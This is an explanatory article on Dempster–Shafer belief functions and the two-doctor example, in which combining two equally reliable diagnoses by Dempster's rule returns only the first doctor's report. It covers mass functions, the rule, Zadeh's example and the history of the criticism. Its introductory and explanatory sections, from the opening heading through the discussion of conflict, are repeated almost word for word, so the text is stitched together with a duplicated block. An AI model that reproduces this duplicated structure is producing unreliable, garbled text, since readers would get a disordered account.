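# The Dempster paradox: when combining two equally reliable sources returns only one of them

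## How does Dempster's rule combine two reports?

Dempster's rule of combination is a formula for merging two uncertain reports on the same question into one. It is the central tool of the theory of belief functions, also called Dempster–Shafer theory or evidence theory. Engineers, statisticians and medical researchers use the theory when evidence comes from separate sources.

In *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2012), Dezert, Wang and Tchamova presented an example that they and others illustrate with two equally reliable doctors who examine the same patient and reach different opinions. Combining the two opinions by Dempster's rule returns the first doctor's report unchanged, even though the second doctor had a real opinion too. Aragão and Alcântara call this pattern the "Dempster Paradox" in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (2024). Critics see a fault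 in the rule, while defenders reply that the result follows from what the two doctors reported. To judge between them, one has to know what counts as a report in this theory and what the rule does with it.

### Where the theory came from

Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, worked out the mathematics in a series of papers in the 1960s. He started from R. A. Fisher's "fiducial" method, which was meant to get probabilities for an unknown quantity from observations without first assuming how probable each value was. Dempster's version gave each hypothesis a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number, and included a rule for combining the results of independent observations.

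Glenn Shafer began studying these papers in 1971, as a doctoral student. He recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016) that he was interested less in the statistics than in the calculus of belief inside it, which he thought would also suit ordinary, non-statistical evidence. He renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and published the theory in 1976 as *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. In his *Foreword* to a later collection of papers, he adds that he named the rule after Dempster and that J. A. Barnett coined "Dempster–Shafer theory" in 1981.

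Some special cases of Dempster's rule are much older. Gordon and Shortliffe report in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* that the rule for a question with only two possible answers appears in a book Johann Heinrich Lambert published in 1764.

### What a report looks like

Dempster's rule starts from a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Shafer called this list the frame of discernment, or frame for short. Here the frame, written Θ, is {A, B, C}, where A is a brain tumour, B a concussion and C meningitis.

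A source's report is a **mass function**, written *m* (many papers call it a "basic belief assignment" or "bba"). It divides a total belief of 1 among sets of answers, with nothing on the empty set. A set with mass above zero is a focal set. A set can contain several answers, and this is where the theory departs from ordinary probability. Mass on {A, B} is belief that the patient has a tumour or a concussion, with no hint as to which. Mass on Θ is belief the source does not assign to anything more specific. A doctor who puts all the mass on Θ has given a vacuous report, which represents complete ignorance.

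The **core** of a report is the union of its focal sets, which contains every answer the report leaves possible. *A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (2021) defines the term this way, but Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, use it for the collection of focal sets itself.

The mass on a set is the probability that the evidence establishes that the answer lies in that set and establishes nothing narrower. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, gives a military example. An enemy is about to attack one of five targets: two cities, c1 and c2, and three bases, b1, b2 and b3. An ally reports that the target is b1 or c1, over a link that has a 0.1 probability of being out of order. We can rely on the report only if the link works, so {b1, c1} gets mass 0.9. The remaining 0.1 goes to Θ and does not count against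 b1 and c1, because a broken link gives us no information about the target.

From the masses one computes two further numbers for any set X:

$$\text{Bel}(X)=\sum_{Y\subseteq X} m(Y), \qquad \text{Pl}(X)=\sum_{Y\cap X\neq\emptyset} m(Y)$$

The **belief** in a set X is the mass that lies wholly inside X, and the **plausibility** of X is the mass on sets that overlap X. In Pichon's example, the belief in b1 is 0 because no mass is assigned to b1 alone, and its plausibility is 1 because every focal set contains it. The set of b2 and c2 has belief 0 and plausibility 0.1. The difference between the two numbers is mass that further evidence might still move towards the set or away from it.

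Mass on {A, B} supports the pair as a whole, without dividing that support between A and B. A doctor who is sure that the patient does not have meningitis, but has no idea whether the cause is a tumour or concussion, puts all the mass on {A, B}. Another doctor who is just as sure that it is not meningitis, but knows from long experience that such cases divide evenly, puts 0.5 on A and 0.5 on B. Both have belief 1 in {A, B}, but for A alone the first doctor has belief 0 and plausibility 1, while the second has 0.5 for both. Gordon and Shortliffe give the example of a laboratory smear that narrows an infection down to the gram-negative bacteria. They write that a Bayesian might spread the weight equally over the organisms in that group, and would then lose the difference between not knowing and being equally certain of each.

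### The rule

The idea behind the rule is easiest to see when nobody is in doubt. Suppose one source knows for sure that the answer lies in a set F and another knows for sure that it lies in G. Someone who trusts both, as Denœux (2020), in *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets*, puts it, can infer that the answer lies in both sets at once, in F ∩ G. Someone who trusts only that at least one of them is right can infer no more than F ∪ G. Dempster's rule is the first inference, carried out for every pair of focal sets and weighted by their masses:

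1. Pair each focal set of the first report with each focal set of the second, and multiply the two masses.
2. Give each product to the intersection of the two sets.
3. Add up the products for which the two sets have no answer in common. This total is the **conflict**, K.
4. Drop K, and divide everything that is left by 1 − K so that the masses again sum to 1. This last step is normalisation.

As a formula, for any non-empty set Z,

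$$m_{12}(Z)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{X\cap Y=Z} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y), \qquad K=\sum_{X\cap Y=\emptyset} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y)$$

The simplest application goes back to Bishop George Hooper, who in 1699 asked how far to believe two independent witnesses who testify to the same event. If they are reliable with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the chance that neither is reliable is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the degree of belief in the event is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Dempster's rule gives the same figure because it assigns three of the four products (0.3, 0.3 and 0.2) to the event and the fourth (0.2) to Θ.

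### An ordinary case

Now let two doctors disagree a little. The first puts 0.6 on a brain tumour and leaves 0.4 on Θ. The second puts 0.5 on "tumour or concussion", 0.2 on meningitis and 0.3 on Θ. Six products result:

| | second: {A, B}, 0.5 | second: C, 0.2 | second: Θ, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **first: A, 0.6** | A, 0.30 | empty, 0.12 | A, 0.18 |
| **first: Θ, 0.4** | {A, B}, 0.20 | C, 0.08 | Θ, 0.12 |

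One cell is empty because a patient with exactly one of the three conditions cannot have both a tumour and meningitis. Its mass is the conflict, K = 0.12, so the rule divides each of the other masses by 1 − K = 0.88. The two cells for A sum to 0.48, which becomes 0.48/0.88 ≈ 0.545.

| Set | First doctor | Second doctor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.545 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.227 |
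| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.091 |
| Θ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.136 |

(The rounded figures in the last column sum to 0.999.) Both doctors' reports affect the result. The combined report still leans towards a tumour, but less strongly than the first doctor's, entirely because the second doctor put 0.2 on meningitis. If the second doctor had left that 0.2 on Θ, there would have been no conflict and A would have stayed at exactly 0.6. The second doctor's mass on {A, B} raises belief in "tumour or concussion" to 0.773, compared with 0.6 in the first doctor's report and 0.5 in the second's.

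Replacing "I can't tell which" with equal shares changes the evidence, and therefore also the combined result. Combining the first doctor's report with that of the colleague who put everything on {A, B} produces no conflict and gives 0.6 on A and 0.4 on {A, B}. Combining it instead with the report of the colleague who put 0.5 on each of A and B gives K = 0.3, because the first doctor's mass on A conflicts with the colleague's mass on B. The result is then 0.714 on A and 0.286 on B.

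### Why the conflict disappears

Step 4 discards 12 per cent of the product mass, which needs a justification. Shafer gave one with a story about coded messages, and Pichon uses it to derive the rule. Each source sends a message in a code drawn at random from a known list with known chances. We see the message but do not know which code the sender used, and the message would mean something different in each code. The mass on a set is the chance that the message means "the answer is in this set".

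In the doctors' case, there is a 0.6 chance that the first message means "tumour" and a 0.2 chance that the second means "meningitis". If the two draws are independent, the chance of that pair is 0.12. But the pair decodes to something impossible, so the senders cannot have used it. The right response is to condition on this by removing the impossible pairs and rescaling the chances of the rest, which is all normalisation does.

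Pichon points out that striking out some pairs makes the two codes dependent, although the derivation began by assuming they were independent. In the worked case, the chance that the second message means "meningitis" drops from 0.2 to 0.091 because of what the first message might mean. He answers that the draws were independent when they happened and that the observation came afterwards. This seems right to me as a matter of probability. Two fair dice also become correlated once someone announces their total.

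## How does Dempster's rule combine two reports?

Dempster's rule of combination is a formula for merging two uncertain reports on the same question into one. It is the central tool of the theory of belief functions, also called Dempster–Shafer theory or evidence theory. Engineers and statisticians use the theory to combine evidence from separate sources, for instance in medical diagnosis or sensor fusion.

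*On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Dezert, Wang and Tchamova, 2012) gives an example in which two equally reliable doctors examine the same patient and reach different opinions. Combining the two opinions by Dempster's rule returns exactly the first doctor's report, even though the second doctor's report was also informative. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (Aragão and Alcântara, 2024) calls this pattern the "Dempster Paradox". Critics see a fault in the rule, while defenders reply that the result follows from what the two doctors reported. Judging between them requires knowing what counts as a report in this theory and how the rule operates on it.

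### Where the theory came from

Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, worked out the mathematics in a series of papers in the 1960s. He started from R. A. Fisher's "fiducial" method, which was meant to derive probabilities for an unknown quantity from observations, without first assuming how probable each value was. Dempster's version gave each hypothesis a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number, and included a rule for combining the results of independent observations.

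Glenn Shafer began an intensive study of these papers in 1971, as a doctoral student. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), he recalls being interested less in the statistics than in the calculus of belief within it, which he thought would also suit non-statistical evidence. He renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and published the theory in 1976 as *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. In his *Foreword* to a later collection of papers, he adds that he named the rule after Dempster and that J. A. Barnett coined "Dempster–Shafer theory" in 1981.

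Some special cases of the rule are much older. Gordon and Shortliffe report in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* that the version for questions with only two possible answers appears in a book Johann Heinrich Lambert published in 1764.

### What a report looks like

Dempster's rule starts from a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Shafer called this list the frame of discernment, or frame for short, and its symbol is Θ. Here Θ = {A, B, C}, where A is a brain tumour, B a concussion and C meningitis.

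A source's report takes the form of a *mass function*, written *m*, which assigns shares of belief to sets of answers. The shares sum to 1, and the empty set gets none. (Many papers call a mass function a "basic belief assignment" or "bba".) A set with mass above zero is a *focal set*. A focal set may contain one answer or several, and unlike in ordinary probability, a source can put mass on several answers together without dividing it among them. Mass on {A, B} is belief that the patient has a tumour or a concussion, with no indication of which. Mass on Θ is belief that the source leaves uncommitted. A doctor who puts all the mass on Θ has given a *vacuous* report, which represents complete ignorance.

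The *core* of a report is the union of its focal sets, meaning every answer the report leaves possible (*A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions*, 2021). Tchamova and Dezert's *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* instead uses the word for the collection of focal sets itself.

The mass on a set is the probability that the evidence shows that the answer is in that set and shows nothing more specific. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, gives a military example. An enemy is about to attack one of five targets: two cities, c1 and c2, and three bases, b1, b2 and b3. An ally reports that the target is b1 or c1, over a link that has a 0.1 probability of being broken. The defenders know that the target is b1 or c1 if the link works, and know nothing if it is broken. So {b1, c1} gets mass 0.9, and Θ, the set of all five targets, gets 0.1.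 The 0.1 does not count against b1 or c1, because a broken link is no evidence for the other three targets.

The masses yield two further numbers for any set X:

$$\text{Bel}(X)=\sum_{Y\subseteq X} m(Y), \qquad \text{Pl}(X)=\sum_{Y\cap X\neq\emptyset} m(Y)$$

The *belief* in a set X is the total mass on subsets of X, and its *plausibility* is the total mass on sets that overlap X. In Pichon's example, b1 has belief 0, since no mass sits on b1 alone, and plausibility 1, since every focal set contains it. The pair {b2, c2} has belief 0 and plausibility 0.1. The difference between belief and plausibility is mass that further evidence might still move towards the set or away from it.

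Mass on {A, B} supports the pair without dividing that support between A and B. Suppose one doctor is sure that the patient has either a tumour or concussion but has no idea which. All of that doctor's mass goes on {A, B}. A second doctor is just as sure that it is one of the two, but knows from long experience that such cases divide evenly, so puts 0.5 on A and 0.5 on B. Both doctors have belief 1 in {A, B}. For A alone, the first has belief 0 and plausibility 1, while the second has 0.5 for both. Gordon and Shortliffe give the example of a laboratory smear that narrows an infection down to the gram-negative bacteria. They write that a Bayesian might spread the weight equally over the organisms in that group, and would then lose the difference between not knowing and being equally certain of each.

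### The rule

The idea behind the rule is easiest to see when nobody is in doubt. Suppose one source knows for sure that the answer lies in a set F and another knows for sure that it lies in G. Someone who trusts both, as Denœux (2020), in *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets*, explains, can infer that the answer lies in both sets at once, in F ∩ G. Someone who trusts only that at least one of them is right can infer no more than F ∪ G. Dempster's rule repeats the first of these inferences for every pair of focal sets and weights each pair by the product of its masses:

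1. Pair each focal set of the first report with each focal set of the second, and multiply the two masses.
2. Give each product to the intersection of the two sets.
3. Add up the products for which the two sets have no answer in common. This total is the *conflict*, K.
4. Drop K, and divide everything that is left by 1 − K so that the masses again sum to 1. This last step is *normalisation*.

As a formula, for any non-empty set Z,

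$$m_{12}(Z)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{X\cap Y=Z} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y), \qquad K=\sum_{X\cap Y=\emptyset} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y)$$

The simplest application goes back to Bishop George Hooper, who in 1699 wrote about how far to believe two independent witnesses who testify to the same event. If they are reliable with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the chance that neither is reliable is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the degree of belief in the event is 0.8. Dempster's rule also gives 0.8, because it assigns three of the four products (0.3, 0.3 and 0.2) to the event and the remaining 0.2 to Θ.

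### An ordinary case

Now let two doctors disagree a little. The first puts 0.6 on a brain tumour and leaves 0.4 on Θ. The second puts 0.5 on "tumour or concussion", 0.2 on meningitis and 0.3 on Θ. Six products result:

| | Second: {A, B}, 0.5 | Second: C, 0.2 | Second: Θ, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: A, 0.6 | A, 0.30 | empty, 0.12 | A, 0.18 |
| First: Θ, 0.4 | {A, B}, 0.20 | C, 0.08 | Θ, 0.12 |

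One cell is empty because a patient with exactly one of the three conditions cannot have both a tumour and meningitis. So K = 0.12, and the remaining masses sum to 0.88. The two cells for A add up to 0.48, so A's combined mass is 0.48 / 0.88 = 0.545.

| Set | First doctor | Second doctor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.545 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.227 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.091 |
| Θ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.136 |

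Both doctors' reports affect the result. Belief in a tumour is lower in the combined report than in the first doctor's, entirely because the second doctor put 0.2 on meningitis. Had the second doctor left that 0.2 on Θ, there would have been no conflict and A would have stayed at 0.6. The second doctor's mass on {A, B} also has an effect. Belief in "tumour or concussion" is 0.6 for the first doctor, 0.5 for the second, and 0.773 after combination.

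Replacing "I can't tell which" with equal shares changes the evidence, and so changes the combined result. Combining the first doctor's report with that of the colleague who put everything on {A, B} produces no conflict and gives 0.6 on A and 0.4 on {A, B}. Combining it instead with the report of the colleague who put 0.5 on each of A and B gives a K of 0.3, because the first doctor's mass on A conflicts with the colleague's mass on B. The result is then 0.714 on A and 0.286 on B.

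### Why the conflict disappears

Step 4 discards 12 per cent of the product mass, which needs a justification. Shafer justified it with a story about coded messages, which Pichon uses to derive the rule. Each source sends a message in a code drawn at random from a known list with known chances. The message's meaning depends on the code, but the receiver does not know which code the sender used. The mass on a set is the chance that the message means "the answer is in this set".

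In the doctors' case there is a 0.6 chance that the first message means "tumour" and a 0.2 chance that the second means "meningitis". If the two draws are independent, the chance of that pair is 0.12. But the two diagnoses cannot both be true, so the senders cannot have used that pair of codes. The receiver rules out all such impossible pairs and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1, as one would with any new information about chances.

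Pichon notices that, oddly, the two codes are no longer independent once the receiver strikes out some pairs, although the derivation assumed that they were. In the worked case, the chance that the second message means "meningitis" has dropped from 0.2 to 0.091 because of what the first message might mean. He replies that the draws were independent when they happened and that the observation came afterwards. This is sound as probability, since two fair dice are also rolled independently but become dependent once someone announces their total.

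### Order, ignorance and total conflict

The order in which reports are combined does not affect the result. Gordon and Shortliffe follow a jaundiced patient through three observations: the first supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree 0.6, the second counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, and the third supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. The first two do not conflict, but adding the third produces a conflict of 0.56, and the final masses include 0.545 on hepatitis and 0.191 on cirrhosis. If the last two observations are combined first, all the conflict arises in that step, but the final masses are the same.

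Combining a report with a vacuous one returns the original report. The vacuous report's only focal set is Θ, so every product goes to X ∩ Θ = X, and K is 0. A combination that equals one of its two inputs is therefore not strange in itself. Aragão and Alcântara's formal definition of the anomaly requires only that the two reports differ and that the result match one of them, which a vacuous second report would satisfy trivially. The paradox depends on a condition they add when they discuss the doctors, that neither doctor is ignorant.

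The rule is undefined when the two reports conflict completely. If one doctor puts all the mass on {A, B} and the other puts all of it on C, every product falls on the empty set, so K is 1 and the formula becomes 0/0.

For a single answer, as Denœux notes, the combined plausibility is the product of the two plausibilities divided by 1 − K. In the worked case, meningitis has plausibility 0.4 for the first doctor and 0.5 for the second, so its combined plausibility is 0.2 / 0.88, or 0.227. This shortcut works only for single answers; for larger sets, the combined plausibility has to be computed from the masses.

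### When the rule applies

Shafer's book requires that the reports rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence" and that the frame be fine enough to represent how those bodies interact. He illustrates the second requirement with a burglary in which some evidence points to an inside job and other evidence suggests that the burglar was tall. If an insider might have had a stool to stand on, the frame has to distinguish the case with a stool from the case without one. Otherwise, the calculation cannot account for how the two lines of evidence bear on each other.

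Whether pieces of evidence are distinct is a matter of judgement. Shafer once used the theory to work out which of two rooms in his Kansas farmhouse was the original building, drawing on hints in the ceiling and crawl space, talk with the neighbours and his own knowledge of how people built there. Nothing in the mathematics shows that these are separate pieces of evidence. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory has methods for deciding whether data are independent. Shafer replied that a Bayesian also has to judge whether those methods fit the case before using them.

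The other condition, which Denœux and Pichon both state, is that the sources are reliable. Each source may be uncertain about what its evidence means, but whatever the evidence does mean must be true. Hooper's unreliable witnesses meet this condition because their reports already include the doubt about them, as mass on Θ. If a report leaves out this doubt, it can be added by discounting, a separate step in Shafer's book that moves a fixed share of the mass to Θ before the reports are combined.

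Shafer wrote in 1976 that, under these conditions, the rule "corresponds to the pooling of evidence". Gordon and Shortliffe quote his admission that he could give "no conclusive a priori argument" for the rule, and said only that it does seem to reflect such pooling. Dezert and colleagues challenged the claim about pooling, and built their example so that nobody could blame the result on a breach of the conditions. Tchamova and Dezert stipulate that the two sources are independent and equally reliable, and that neither is ignorant.

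## What is the two-doctor example?

The two-doctor example keeps the frame {A, B, C} and leaves the masses adjustable. Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination and the Foundations* (2012), fix both reports with three numbers, a, b1 and b2:

| Focal set | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| A (tumour) | a | 0 |
| {A, B} (tumour or concussion) | 1 − a | b1 |
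| C (meningitis) | 0 | 1 − b1 − b2 |
| Θ (any of the three) | 0 | b2 |

The number a can be anything from 0 to 1. Both b1 and b2 must be positive, and their sum cannot exceed 1. Because b1 is positive, the second doctor always puts some mass on a set smaller than the whole frame, so the second report is never vacuous. The two reports never conflict completely, because b1 + b2 is positive.

The first doctor is certain that the patient has a tumour or a concussion, and has evidence of strength a that it is the tumour. The second doctor has some evidence for "tumour or concussion", usually some for meningitis, and leaves the rest uncommitted. In the earlier, ordinary case, the first doctor kept 0.4 on Θ. Here the first doctor puts all the mass that is not on A on {A, B}, which leaves no room for meningitis.

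Tchamova and Dezert add a third assumption of their own to independence and equal reliability in this example. They assume that both sources are informative and that the fusion should therefore take both opinions into account "in equal rights manner". Readers can check against the table that both doctors are informative, but equal treatment is a requirement on the combination rule, and anyone who accepts it has already accepted much of the criticism that follows.

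### Working it through

Let a = 0.6 and b1 = b2 = 0.1. The second doctor then puts 0.8 on meningitis and 0.1 each on {A, B} and Θ. Multiplying the masses pair by pair gives:

| | Second: {A, B}, 0.1 | Second: C, 0.8 | Second: Θ, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: A, 0.6 | A, 0.06 | empty, 0.48 | A, 0.06 |
| First: {A, B}, 0.4 | {A, B}, 0.04 | empty, 0.32 | {A, B}, 0.04 |

The mass on A is 0.12 and the mass on {A, B} is 0.08. The two cells with empty intersections hold the conflict, K = 0.8, which is discarded. Dividing the remaining masses by 0.2 gives 0.6 on A and 0.4 on {A, B}, the same as the first doctor's report.

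The second doctor gave meningitis a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 0.9, but both are 0 after the combination. The second doctor's doubts about a tumour also have no effect. That doctor gave a tumour a plausibility of only 0.2, but its combined plausibility is 1, the same as for the first doctor alone.

Now suppose the second doctor only mildly suspects meningitis, with b1 = 0.5 and b2 = 0.4, which leaves 0.1 on C. The products for A are 0.30 and 0.24, and those for {A, B} are 0.20 and 0.16. The conflict is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1. Dividing 0.54 and 0.36 by 0.9 gives 0.6 and 0.4 again. Other choices of b1 and b2 end in the same place:

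| b1 | b2 | Second doctor's mass on meningitis | K | A and {A, B} before normalisation | A and {A, B} after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.012 and 0.008 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.12 and 0.08 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.54 and 0.36 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

The general calculation is short. Before normalisation,

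$$m_{12}(A)=a(b_1+b_2), \qquad m_{12}(\{A,B\})=(1-a)(b_1+b_2), \qquad K=1-b_1-b_2.$$

Normalisation divides by 1 − K, which equals b1 + b2, and that factor cancels, so the result depends only on a. If the first doctor's mass on A had been 0.2, the combined mass on A would also be 0.2, whatever the second doctor thought.

The top row of the table is more surprising than the last. In the top row, the second doctor is nearly sure of meningitis, yet the combined report gives it no support. In the last row, the second doctor puts nothing on meningitis and gives partial support to "tumour or concussion". The first doctor is already certain of that, so few people would expect the second opinion to change anything.

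### Zadeh's example

The two-doctor example has a famous predecessor with the same three diseases. Lotfi Zadeh, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded fuzzy set theory, described it in a 1979 memo. Both doctors assign 0.1 to a tumour, but one assigns 0.9 to meningitis and the other assigns 0.9 to concussion.

| | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
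| The other doctor | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Combined by Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only one pair of diagnoses is compatible, tumour with tumour, and its product is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The other three products are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.09, so K = 0.99. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) gives the same figure. (DSmT is Dezert–Smarandache theory, a rival framework that Dezert helped to develop.) Normalisation turns the remaining 0.01 into 1, so the combined result treats a tumour as certain even though both doctors thought it unlikely.

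The example also appears with more extreme numbers. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, the R Project's statistics package tutorial *Zadeh Example*, and *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) all use 0.99 and 0.01, and the last calculates the conflict as 0.9999. The rule still returns a tumour with certainty. Dezert, Tchamova and Han point out in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example* that this result stays the same whatever probabilities the doctors assign to the other diagnoses.

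In both examples, the output does not respond to numbers one would expect to matter, but the examples differ in which doctors exclude diseases. Each of Zadeh's doctors gives 0 to the disease the other thinks most likely, which *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) explains as holding it to be impossible. The combined result is a tumour because it is the only disease that neither doctor has excluded. In the two-doctor example, only the first doctor excludes anything. The second doctor may be nearly sure of meningitis but assigns b2 to Θ, and so leaves a tumour and a concussion possible.

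If the results of Zadeh's example and the two-doctor example are wrong, they are wrong in opposite directions. Zadeh's second opinion takes the tumour from 0.1 to certainty, and the combined report resembles neither doctor's. In the two-doctor example, the second opinion has no effect, and the combined report is exactly the first doctor's. Zadeh's example is also symmetrical. Swapping the two doctors' favoured diagnoses gives the same answer, so the rule can't be said to favour either doctor.

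The difference that mattered most to Dezert and Tchamova concerns the conflict, K. Suppose Zadeh's doctors give a tumour probabilities p and q, and each puts the rest on a diagnosis that the other rules out. Only the product pq survives, so K = 1 − pq and the combined probability of a tumour is 1. This result is startling only when p and q are small, which makes K close to 1. With p = q = 0.9, K falls to 0.19, but certainty is much less strange because both doctors already expected a tumour.

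Defenders of the rule could therefore reply that nobody should use it when conflict is high. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* reports this as a common argument, and Aragão and Alcântara describe it as widely accepted. (R. Haenni argued instead in 2005 that the fault lay in how Zadeh had modelled the doctors.) A threshold on K would rule out Zadeh's example but not the two-doctor example with K = 0.1.

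That rules out the reply as a general defence, since the second doctor's report has no effect on the result at any level of conflict. But the example is less troubling when conflict is low. At K = 0.1 the second doctor has put 0.5 on "tumour or concussion" and left another 0.4 uncommitted, so the first doctor's report overrides only a slight suspicion of meningitis. A cautious user would still have flagged the most counterintuitive version, with 0.8 or 0.98 on meningitis, for high conflict.

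### How the example was published and named

*Infinite classes of counter-examples* appeared in 2004, so the search for cases beyond Zadeh's was well under way before the two-doctor example. Dezert, of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and Tchamova, of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, presented their preliminary ideas in April 2011 at a spring school on belief functions in Autrans, France. In the abstract of their contribution, they promised "an infinite number of cases" in which Dempster's rule responds badly although the conflict is low, and recommended PCR5, a rule from Dezert–Smarandache theory, as the better method.

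Two conference papers followed in 2012. Dezert and Tchamova wrote one with Pei Wang of Temple University for the International Conference on Information Fusion, held in Singapore in July. Wang had published a paper in 1994 on what he called a defect in Dempster–Shafer theory. Dezert and Tchamova wrote the other alone, for an IEEE conference on intelligent systems in Sofia.

They returned to the example in a longer article in the *International Journal of Intelligent Systems* in March 2014, where they also disputed the idea that Dempster's rule generalises Bayes' rule. Dezert and Tchamova later corrected a mathematical mistake in that article in *Erratum of paper entitled On the Validity of Dempster's Fusion Rule*. They had claimed that Bayes' rule for combining sources is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the sources could change the answer, but it is associative. The correction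 concerns Bayes' rule from page 239 onwards and does not affect the arithmetic in the two-doctor example.

The 2012 Sofia paper presents three abstract hypotheses and two sources, and its footnotes suggest that these could be three illnesses and two physicians. Aragão and Alcântara, computer scientists at the Federal University of Ceará in Brazil, gave the hypotheses the disease names used here. They credit the pattern to the Singapore paper and propose a new fusion method meant to avoid it. They call the pattern the Dempster Paradox. The name can mislead because Dempster neither devised the example nor noticed the pattern in it, and other writers use "paradox" for Zadeh's case.

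### What its authors concluded

In the Singapore paper, Dezert and colleagues describe the effect as the possible "dictatorial power" of one source over all the others. Tchamova and Dezert use the same phrase in the Sofia paper. In their account, the first doctor dictates the outcome and the rule treats the second like someone who knows nothing, although the two are assumed to be equally reliable. They call the result "not acceptable at all" and warn against using the rule where health, defence or security is at stake.

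Both papers also speak of a "minority opinion", a phrase that makes more sense with more than two doctors. Combining the first report with the second returns the first, so adding more reports with the same pattern as the second still returns the first. If a hundred colleagues, working from independent evidence, each put 0.8 on meningitis, the combined report would still give 0.6 to a tumour, 0.4 to "tumour or concussion" and nothing to meningitis. The rule is harder to defend here than with two doctors, because a hundred independent findings of meningitis would make most people doubt the one doctor who had excluded it.

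*Resolving Zadehs Paradox* also uses the word "dictatorial", but to describe how a tiny agreement between Zadeh's doctors grows into certainty. Neither doctor is dictatorial in the sense that Dezert and his co-authors mean.

The two 2012 papers draw conclusions of different strength from the same table. In the Singapore paper, Dezert and colleagues take the more moderate line. They conclude that the theory does not apply to the combination of evidence in general, but only to certain situations that still have to be identified. They ask what Shafer means by the "pooling of evidence" and whether an experiment could carry it out. They also ask whether a source's assertion that the answer lies in some set is an absolute truth, or a truth relative to what the source knows so far. They think evidence from elsewhere should be able to revise any opinion based on partial evidence. They attribute the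 problem to how the theory interprets evidence and belief, and regard the level of conflict as a side issue.

In Sofia, Tchamova and Dezert went much further and offered a theorem that Dempster–Shafer theory is wrong because its foundations contradict each other. They argue that when a source gives an answer zero plausibility, that answer becomes permanently impossible, so the source's report must count as absolute truth in the theory. But the rule is undefined when two sources entirely exclude each other's answers. They take this to mean that there is only one absolute truth and that the two sources cannot both possess it. Under the theory, they conclude, each source both has and lacks absolute truth.

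If one doctor is certain of "tumour or concussion" and another is certain of meningitis, at least one of them is wrong, so the condition that both sources are reliable has failed. A rule that assumes reliable sources can fail to give a result in that case without being inconsistent, just as a system of equations can have no solution. Only the first step of the argument holds, namely that once the first doctor assigns zero to meningitis, no later evidence can raise it.

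## Why does the second report change nothing?

The first doctor's zero explains why the combined report gives no mass to meningitis. It doesn't by itself explain why the balance between "tumour" and "tumour or concussion" stays at exactly 0.6 to 0.4, even though the second doctor spreads mass over three sets. The balance stays the same because of the first doctor's zero, a particular feature of the sets the second doctor uses, and normalisation. Changing any one of the three would change the output.

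### How the mass moves

Dempster's rule multiplies a mass from each report and assigns the product to the intersection of the two sets. The first doctor's mass can therefore stay on its original set, move to a smaller set inside it, or fall on the empty set. That mass starts on A and {A, B}, neither of which contains C, so none of it can end up on a set containing C, whatever the second report is. Tchamova and Dezert reach the same conclusion by showing that any combined mass on a set containing C is a sum of products, each with a zero from the first report as a factor.

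The second doctor uses the sets {A, B}, C and Θ. Both {A, B} and Θ contain A and B, while C contains neither. Intersecting {A, B} or Θ with any of the first doctor's sets leaves that set unchanged, and intersecting C with any of them gives the empty set. So the second doctor has no set that could narrow {A, B} to A alone or B alone.

Klawonn and Smets (2013), in *The Dynamic of Belief in the Transferable Belief Model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices*, have a convenient way to write this down. They work in Smets's version of the theory, which treats masses as degrees of belief with no probabilities underneath, and they turn a new report into a table of flows. For each set, the table gives the share of existing mass that each of its subsets receives. With the standard numbers, the second doctor's report does the following to the first doctor's mass:

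| Existing mass on | Share that stays | Share that moves to a smaller set | Share lost to the empty set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| {A, B} | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The two rows are identical. Both sets keep b1 + b2 of their mass, which is a fifth here. The ratio between them is therefore still three to two, and normalisation restores the first report's figures.

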